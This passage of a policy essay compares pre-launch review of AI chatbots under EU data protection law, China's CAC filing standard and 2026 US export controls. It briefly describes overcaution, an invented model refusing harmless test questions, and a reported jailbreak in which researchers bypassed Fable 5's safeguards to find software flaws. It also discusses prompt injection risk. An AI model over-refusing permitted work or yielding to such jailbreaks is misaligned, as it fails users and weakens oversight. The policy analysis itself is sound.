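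Under Article 36, a controller must consult the authority first if the assessment shows a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this would cover almost every product that needs an assessment. But *Prior Consultation*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, applies the requirement only to high risks that remain after the controller has added safeguards. A company that judges its own safeguards sufficient therefore doesn't have to consult the authority.

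If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can take six more weeks in complex cases and pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its general powers under Article 58, which include ordering changes and banning the use of the data. The controller has to consult the authority but doesn't normally need its approval. However, Article 36 lets member states require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including public health, so a country could already require a public hospital to get permission before launching an assistant.

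### Bard's postponed launch

Google unveiled its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and had released it in the US and the UK by March. In May it told the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, that it planned to launch Bard in the EU in June. In the week of the planned launch, deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the commission had not had "sight of a data protection impact assessment", according to Silicon Republic. The commission sent Google detailed questions, and Google postponed the launch.

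Bard launched in the EU on 13 July. The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023) reports that Google had added clear notices about how it used and stored data, and that users could refuse to have their conversations reviewed. Google also agreed to send the commission a report after three months. According to CPO Magazine, Google gave regulators an impact assessment but did not publish it. Google kept a user's activity for up to 18 months by default, and the user could reduce this to three. The publicly known changes all concerned information and choices for users, not how well Bard resisted attack.

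The timing was different in the UK, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU. By the time the UK's regulator wrote to Google on 15 June to ask for copies of any assessments (ICO, 2023), people there had been using Bard for about three months.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) took further action after the July launch. In September 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the model that Bard had been running on since May 2023. A check at launch cannot prevent that kind of breach, because the developer has already trained the model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC’s Annual Report 2024*, a law firm's summary, describes the commission's approach as "engagement not endorsement".

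### ChatGPT's return to Italy and the annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, acted four months after ChatGPT's release. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 that had exposed some users' data. On 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

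On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and let people object to the use of their data in training. It also had to identify a legal basis for the training, check users' ages, and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after 29 days.

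In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 data breach, had not identified a legal basis before training its models, and had not properly explained how it used data. It also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to carry out the public information campaign the Garante had ordered. The charge about the breach concerned the missing notification, not the bug.

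OpenAI challenged the fine, and in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it. The court ruled only on which authority had the power to decide the case, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. If a company has an establishment in the EU, the GDPR normally gives cross-border cases to the authority in that country. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened proceedings.

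The Garante had sent Ireland the material on continuing breaches and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected that division, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, but the opinion's stated subject was "mainly" such breaches, and the court took that word to mean that others could be included.

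Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, doubts that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland lacks that power, a company could escape punishment for its conduct at launch by opening an EU office before any authority reaches a decision. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal.

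The ruling is less of a threat to authorities' power to stop a product. The court noted that any authority concerned can still take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people's rights. Under the GDPR, these measures can last up to three months, which is longer than the 2023 ban lasted.

### Two authorities and DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, where it came from and why they used it. It also asked whether they stored the data in China and how they trained the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority requested DeepSeek to provide information* (2025) gives the deadline as 20 days. The companies replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

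In its statement of 30 January, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called the reply from the companies behind DeepSeek "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that the app was no longer in Italian app stores but the website still worked there. The Garante objected to the companies' lack of cooperation and to a privacy policy available only in English. Romano, a legal commentator, adds that it found that storing data in China violated data security rules, and that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU. The security finding concerned where the data was stored, so the Garante could reach it without testing DeepSeek's systems.

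Investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. But a fine or ban is hard to enforce against a company with no office in the EU. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and the Italian order did not stop anyone from downloading them. Someone who runs a copy on a private computer sends no data to DeepSeek, which removes the Garante's main concern but does not prevent misuse of the model.

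DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, withdrawing its app from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025 after the commission recommended a pause. The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that people could keep using the website or the app if they already had it.

The commission found that DeepSeek had sent user data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of them, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that in April the commission asked DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for the transfers, have the transferred prompts deleted and publish a privacy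 policy in Korean. The commission also advised it to delete children's data, improve its security and appoint a local representative. These recommendations were not binding, but if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, they would have the force of a correction order and it would have to report on its progress within 60 days.

During the inspection, DeepSeek stopped sending out the prompts, let users refuse to have their data used for training, and added age checks. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. The commission had not yet verified that the cloud provider's copies of the prompts were gone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. DeepSeek also fixed several security flaws that foreign media had already reported. In January, for example, outside researchers had found one of its databases open on the internet.

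### Health data, faces and workplace stress

The Garante has continued to act against products that use sensitive data. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) describes its suspension of a face recognition system at Milan's Linate airport, which kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive. The Garante objected that passengers had too little control over their data. It also warned a start-up whose software analyses workers' chats for signs of psychological stress, even though workers could choose whether to use it.

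During 2025 the Garante continued talks with the health ministry and the national agency for regional health services about an AI platform to support primary care, which was still being planned. At that stage designers can still change where the system stores records and who can open them, which would have been less disruptive for Linate airport than suspending a working system.

The penalty for doing the assessment late can be small. In July 2026 the Garante fined the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) lists a late impact assessment and weak protection for minors among several violations. A developer in a hurry might well prefer a fine of that size to delaying a launch by a month.

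### How late products reach Europeans

Critics of these rules object that Europeans get new products later than other people. Euronews' *Datenschutz bremst Einführung großer Sprachmodelle in Europa* (2026) reports on a study that found data protection rules were slowing the arrival of large language models. Among the best-known cases, the longest completed delay was for Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook and WhatsApp. Privacy authorities halted its European launch (Fortune, 2024) over Meta's plan to train its models on Europeans' posts. A reduced version arrived in March 2025.

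| Product | Authority | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Ireland | Planned launch | About a month |
| ChatGPT | Italy | Service to users in Italy | 29 days |
| DeepSeek | South Korea | New downloads of the app | 72 days |
| DeepSeek | Italy | Processing of Italian users' data | Open-ended |
| Meta AI | Ireland | Planned launch | About nine months |

The table understates the problem in some ways. Bard reached the EU about four months after the US and the UK, and Google may have spent much of that time preparing for European law. A company may also decide not to offer a product in Europe, and no authority would record that as a delay. However, Google could probably have avoided at least part of the one-month postponement by sending its assessment in May.

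Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Google could have added notices and privacy settings to Bard after launch with little lasting harm. But a developer can't easily remove one person's data from a trained model, so the argument for acting early is stronger in Meta's case, which concerned training, even though Meta's delay was much longer.

### What an impact assessment would catch at the hospital

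In all these cases the authorities asked whether the company had a lawful basis for using the data, what it used the data for, who received it and what users could find out or refuse. A company can answer most of these questions with documents. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data secure and to test their security measures regularly, but none of the published demands on Bard, ChatGPT or DeepSeek required anyone to attack the chatbot and report the results.

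An impact assessment would probably catch the imagined hospital assistant's master account, because the assessment has to cover safeguards for the records and an official would ask who can open them. It could easily miss the danger from instructions hidden in incoming letters. The hospital might truthfully write that the assistant reads letters and sends email, and that its supplier filters out malicious text, without anyone checking whether the filter works.

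An authority that had to authorise such products could ask for that check. The existing eight-week deadline would leave time for a serious test, but staff would be harder to find. The Garante carried out 130 inspections of all kinds in 2025 and received 2,415 data breach notifications.

Requiring the hospital to commission the test and attach the results to its impact assessment would be more practical. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a common EU template for impact assessments and a single list of the cases that require one. The template could include a question about prompt injection tests for any assistant that reads outsiders' messages and has access to patient records.

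## China's security assessment before public launch

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, the service usually has to pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. No other country runs a larger mandatory review of AI services before launch. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed it, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). Chinese regulators concentrate on the content of a model's answers, especially about politics, while European data protection authorities focus mostly on what a company does with people's data.

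### Which services need an assessment

The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was strict. The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (DigiChina, 2023) would have required every company to submit a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. It would also have required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model can guarantee. Providers would have had three months to retrain any model that produced banned content so that it wouldn't do so again.

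The final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. They require an assessment only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning services that could shape what people think or bring them together to act. They also require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate, and they drop the three-month deadline. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Sun and Zeng, two legal researchers who compared the versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think comments from companies such as Baidu and from legal experts led to several of the changes.

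The narrower wording still covers most consumer products. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. They said the review covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, and possibly some products meant only for businesses. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023) warned that a product sold to a company may count as public if that company uses it to serve the public, such as by answering customers. A trial version with enough users may also count.

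Whether a service needs a review depends on who can use it and hardly at all on how sensitive its data is. The hospital assistant described earlier would probably be exempt as long as only staff used it, even though it reads patient records. If the hospital opened it to patients, the assistant might need a review.

### How a service gets its filing number

A service that runs on its own model needs a full filing with the CAC. An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler registration with the local branch of the regulator. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* (广州市工业和信息化局), a guide from the city of Guangzhou, lists the steps of a full filing:

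1. The company notifies the provincial regulator and receives a form.
2. It tests its own model and writes a safety assessment report. It also prepares its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial regulator test accounts, some with its moderation filters on and some with them off.
4. The provincial regulator checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again.
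5. The national regulator reviews the documents and the model again, and issues a filing number if it is satisfied.

The accounts without filters are sensible because they let officials see whether a safe answer comes from the model or from the software around it. Evaluators elsewhere often have to ask for such access.

Scholars have disagreed about whether China's pre-launch filing requirement is a licence. The Interim Measures refer to an older procedure for recommendation algorithms, under which a company could file up to ten working days after launch. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang described the duty as registration. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, compared it to licensing, because regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, since officials test models before launch and can make a company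 retrain one several times. The filing therefore amounts to approval in practice. Providers must also file their algorithms separately, a mostly formal step that *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists as a requirement.

Applicants for registration don't have to submit a safety assessment report, according to the Guangzhou guide. This saves work, since officials have already reviewed the underlying model, but an application can add databases and tools that those officials never saw. *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a newspaper report, quotes a December 2026 statement by China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry told application providers that using a filed model does not exempt them and that they must carry out their own assessment. A company may therefore have to do an assessment without having to submit it to anyone.

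### What the national standard tests

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title means both "safety" and "security". The translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals more with harmful output than with deliberate attacks. Such standards are formally voluntary, but this one supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it would have trouble getting a filing number. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

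The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosure of trade secrets, infringement of copyright | 20 |
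| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong medical information | 20 |

Checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the developer must examine a sample, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers the first 29 risks. It must check the data again after collection and then filter everything that remains. In a final check, people review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable. The developer also needs consent to train on personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information.

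The developer then tests the model's answers. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, draws 1,000 at random, and has people judge the model's answers to them. Software judges the answers to a sample of the same size. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tests the model on 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse anything that sounds political. The developer must update all the questions at least monthly.

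### A model that fails twice and then passes

Suppose a company tests three versions of an invented chatbot, and the software check agrees with the human one.

| Test | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 915 | 921 |
| Correct refusals, out of 300 | At least 285 | 290 | 281 | 287 |
| Wrong refusals, out of 300 | At most 15 | 24 | 12 | 14 |
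| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Version 1 is too cautious and refuses 8% of the harmless questions. The company loosens its filter, but version 2 answers 19 questions it should have refused, four more than the standard allows. Version 3 passes all three tests, even though 79 of its 1,000 answers are unacceptable.

These samples are large enough to be useful. A model that would refuse only 93% of all the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of passing a test on 300 of them chosen at random. The bigger weakness is that the 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the standard requires only 20 on privacy and 20 on the misuse of personal information, so a model that failed all 40 could still score about 98%. The eight risks in the first group need at least 400 questions between them, so a model that failed all of those would score at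 most about 80% and fail the test.

An average is also a better measure for offensive text than for attacks, because an insulting answer usually does limited harm, while a single successful attack can be enough to cause a leak.

Developers run these tests themselves. The standard's 2024 draft let them hire an outside agency, but Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that almost nobody did. The regulator then runs its own tests, but the CAC hasn't published what they contain. The technology company NetEase said that provincial regulators often expect more than the standard requires, and recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aiming for a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in making the review sound hard, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed also described a demanding process.

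### Security duties and DeepSeek's open database

The standard does include conventional security duties. A provider must regularly audit the software frameworks and code it builds on, fix the flaws it finds, and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make the model misbehave. It must also monitor input for injection attacks and attempts to steal data. To prevent leaks, it must keep training systems separate from those that answer users.

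Under the standard, assessors check these duties mostly by reviewing records. For example, they look for a monitoring plan and logs, but they don't have to test how the model responds to an email with a hidden instruction. Bit Wise noted that the draft relied on questions and answers and did not require anyone to try to trick the model. The final version keeps the question-and-answer format. A separate Chinese standard on machine learning covers hostile input, and Bit Wise thinks it may apply to some attacks on chatbots.

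A chatbot can give safe answers while its maker's systems are insecure, as the open database that outside researchers found at DeepSeek in January 2025 shows. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the services that had completed filing by the end of that March. Whether the filing came before or after the discovery, tests of the model's answers could not have revealed the open database. The newer rule on separating systems might not have helped either, because a company could keep training apart from its public service and still leave a database open. An ordinary scan of the company's internet addresses would have had a better chance of finding it.

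The police ministry reached a similar conclusion about Chinese AI services in general. In 2026 its officers inspected models and services that had already completed filing or registration. They found most operators focused on stopping the model from saying the wrong thing and had little verifiable control over where data went or how people used it. Some had bought security equipment and never used it, or had written rules that nobody followed. The ministry called filing an entry procedure and "not proof of security". It wants the pre-launch review to include basic security repairs. The ministry's statement gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common each fault was, but the ministry had little reason to exaggerate the failings of a Chinese review.

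The standard gives even less attention to dangerous abilities. The February 2024 technical document it is based on told developers to watch for models that could write malware or help make biological weapons. The drafters removed that passage, and the standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention hacking ability. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The paper presents this as its authors' own view, not China's policy.

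### Filings, waiting times and penalties

Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reports that the CAC had accepted only 64 services by December 2023. The later totals come from Cui, from the CAC, and from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
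| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. It publishes only the filings it accepts. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again, though some may keep doing this for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed filing. The 55% that had not is not a failure rate, because universities and institutes had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to launch them.

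A filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. City officials announced in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) that Beijing had cut its average from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance. The guidance may help companies submit better documents the first time, but officials may also be reviewing them less closely, and the average doesn't show which. The CAC had reasons to speed up. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that it was struggling with the number of applications, and in August of that year its head promised to reduce the cost to companies.

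The penalties for launching without a filing are less clear. The draft included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final Interim Measures dropped them. Regulators must first apply other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which have their own penalties. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

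Enforcement can be broad. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes a campaign that began in April 2026 and removed websites, apps and agents. The campaign targeted many kinds of abuse, so the 14,000 total doesn't show how often companies lose products only for skipping the filing. Users can check to some extent whether an application uses a filed model, because applications have to display the model's name and number.

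### Control over speech

Opponents of mandatory review fear that a government with the power to approve AI models will also control what they say. China is good evidence for this concern. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that censorship there has moved beyond websites and into the design of AI systems. The standard supports this claim. One kind of test requires a model to answer questions about China's political system, and the other requires that its answers not harm the national image. Together, they force developers to teach the model acceptable answers instead of letting it refuse.

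Supporters of review can reply that a government could require security tests without judging a model's political opinions. An official can check whether a hidden instruction makes an assistant email patient records without checking what the assistant says about the government. That's fair, but it depends on the law keeping security tests separate from political ones. In China, one procedure covers both leaks and political opinions, under a single word that means both safety and security, and the regulator doesn't publish its tests or its reasons for sending a model back. A review would be less open to political abuse if the law listed everything the reviewer could test, and if companies could see the reasons for a refusal and appeal to a court.

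### What fast releases can't prove

China's record makes it hard to maintain that mandatory review stifles an industry, as some opponents expect. Chinese developers have launched hundreds of services a year under the rules. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones by only a few months. Worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion by July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026), an industry bulletin reporting a government press conference.

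But much of this activity may never have gone through the review. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so downloads abroad are little evidence of the burden at home. Bit Wise suggested that companies might launch overseas first while waiting for a filing, or sell to businesses instead of consumers. The figures also exclude companies that gave up, and they don't measure how much faster the others would have moved without the rules. A large company can keep a whole compliance team, which a start-up may be unable to afford.

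The speed of new releases is even weaker evidence. ChinaTalk points out that the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and most updates don't appear. The standard calls for a provider to repeat its own assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important". When a Chinese developer releases a stronger model a few weeks after the last one, the regulator may have reviewed it quickly or not at all.

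## The United States in 2026: a voluntary review and two restricted launches

The United States, unlike China, has no national law that makes developers pass a review before they offer a model to the public. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump revoked a requirement that developers give the government their safety test results on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Seventeen months later, his administration imposed an order that led Anthropic to take two new models offline. The administration also persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 approved companies, and it created a review of new models that it describes as voluntary.

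### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. No law would have stopped another developer from releasing a similar model.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements giving the department access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these earlier agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not include every frontier developer. The May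 agreements added three developers, but others could still decline to sign. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that AI companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of a model's hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing models that do well on them, which the order calls "covered frontier models".

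The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model has to be to count as one. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its director must consult other officials, including the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

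The NSA probably knows more than any civilian agency about how skilled attackers work, so it is well placed to judge whether a model would help them. But outsiders can't check a secret threshold, and the NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. In a memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

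Under the framework, developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

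The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could examine it throughout September, but the order doesn't provide for further review in October. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered access for a week would still be within the order's terms. The White House had cut the maximum from 90 days in a draft that Trump walked away from in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

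The order does not require a model to pass anything. It doesn't list the tests officials should run during those 30 days, require them to write a report, or let them delay a launch because of what they find. Developers can expect the government to keep their information confidential, and officials share the benchmark assessments only "as appropriate". The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so officials reviewing a model under section 3 would have had no reason to look for a flaw like EchoLeak.

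The last clause of section 3 prohibits using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because the clause applies only to section 3 and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the order doesn't stop officials from requiring a licence under one of those laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

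### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request.

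Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Officials had first tried to persuade the company to pause the models voluntarily, according to Capacity, a technology news outlet.

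The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes warnings from Amazon and other companies. It adds that US officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

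Anthropic replied that the method gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report and found that many less capable ones could also identify them. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If this is right, shutting off Fable did little to protect anyone from that particular attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim is easier to check than the government's because it named the models, while the government's letter gave no specifics.

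The government could still reasonably have worried that one way around the safeguards might lead to others, and the underlying model was much better at hacking than Haiku. But judging by Gray Swan's contest, every model probably has some such weakness, and Anthropic suspects that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone and recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, frontier developers would essentially have to stop launching new models.

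### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about specific Chinese customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

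The letter gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person.

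The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, while the model's weights stay on a server. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also taken the view that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

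The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. With enough patience, someone can reconstruct something like the original source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs. By that logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable an export either.

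The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a better argument for the government, which is that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item the rules already cover. That would avoid the question of whether the user receives the model. But the letter restricted the models and did not identify any such items or answers. The department has a stronger case with any foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology.

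No court has ruled on whether the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made that argument, among others, in a suit filed on 23 June. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that the company dropped the suit after international access returned. The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would have no ruling to rely on.

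### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again. His letter also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but it did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

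Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report. It blocks that method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's judgment of the old safeguards accurately, the shutdown is harder to justify. The Commerce Department had not published a finding that explained what was wrong with the old safeguards.

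Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, sharing information about serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a common security standard for the industry. Anthropic calls the standard voluntary, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company failed to keep its commitments.

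The dispute showed that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and is developing the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What would make a jailbreak more serious |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It lets attackers do much more than existing tools do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
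| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little skill or effort to use it |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely available or easy to find |

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score higher on discoverability, because it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which many programmers would try anyway. Someone would still have to decide how to weight each criterion and what score justifies taking a model offline. A government could use the scores to explain why it took a model offline, but it should be wary of letting developers score their own models.

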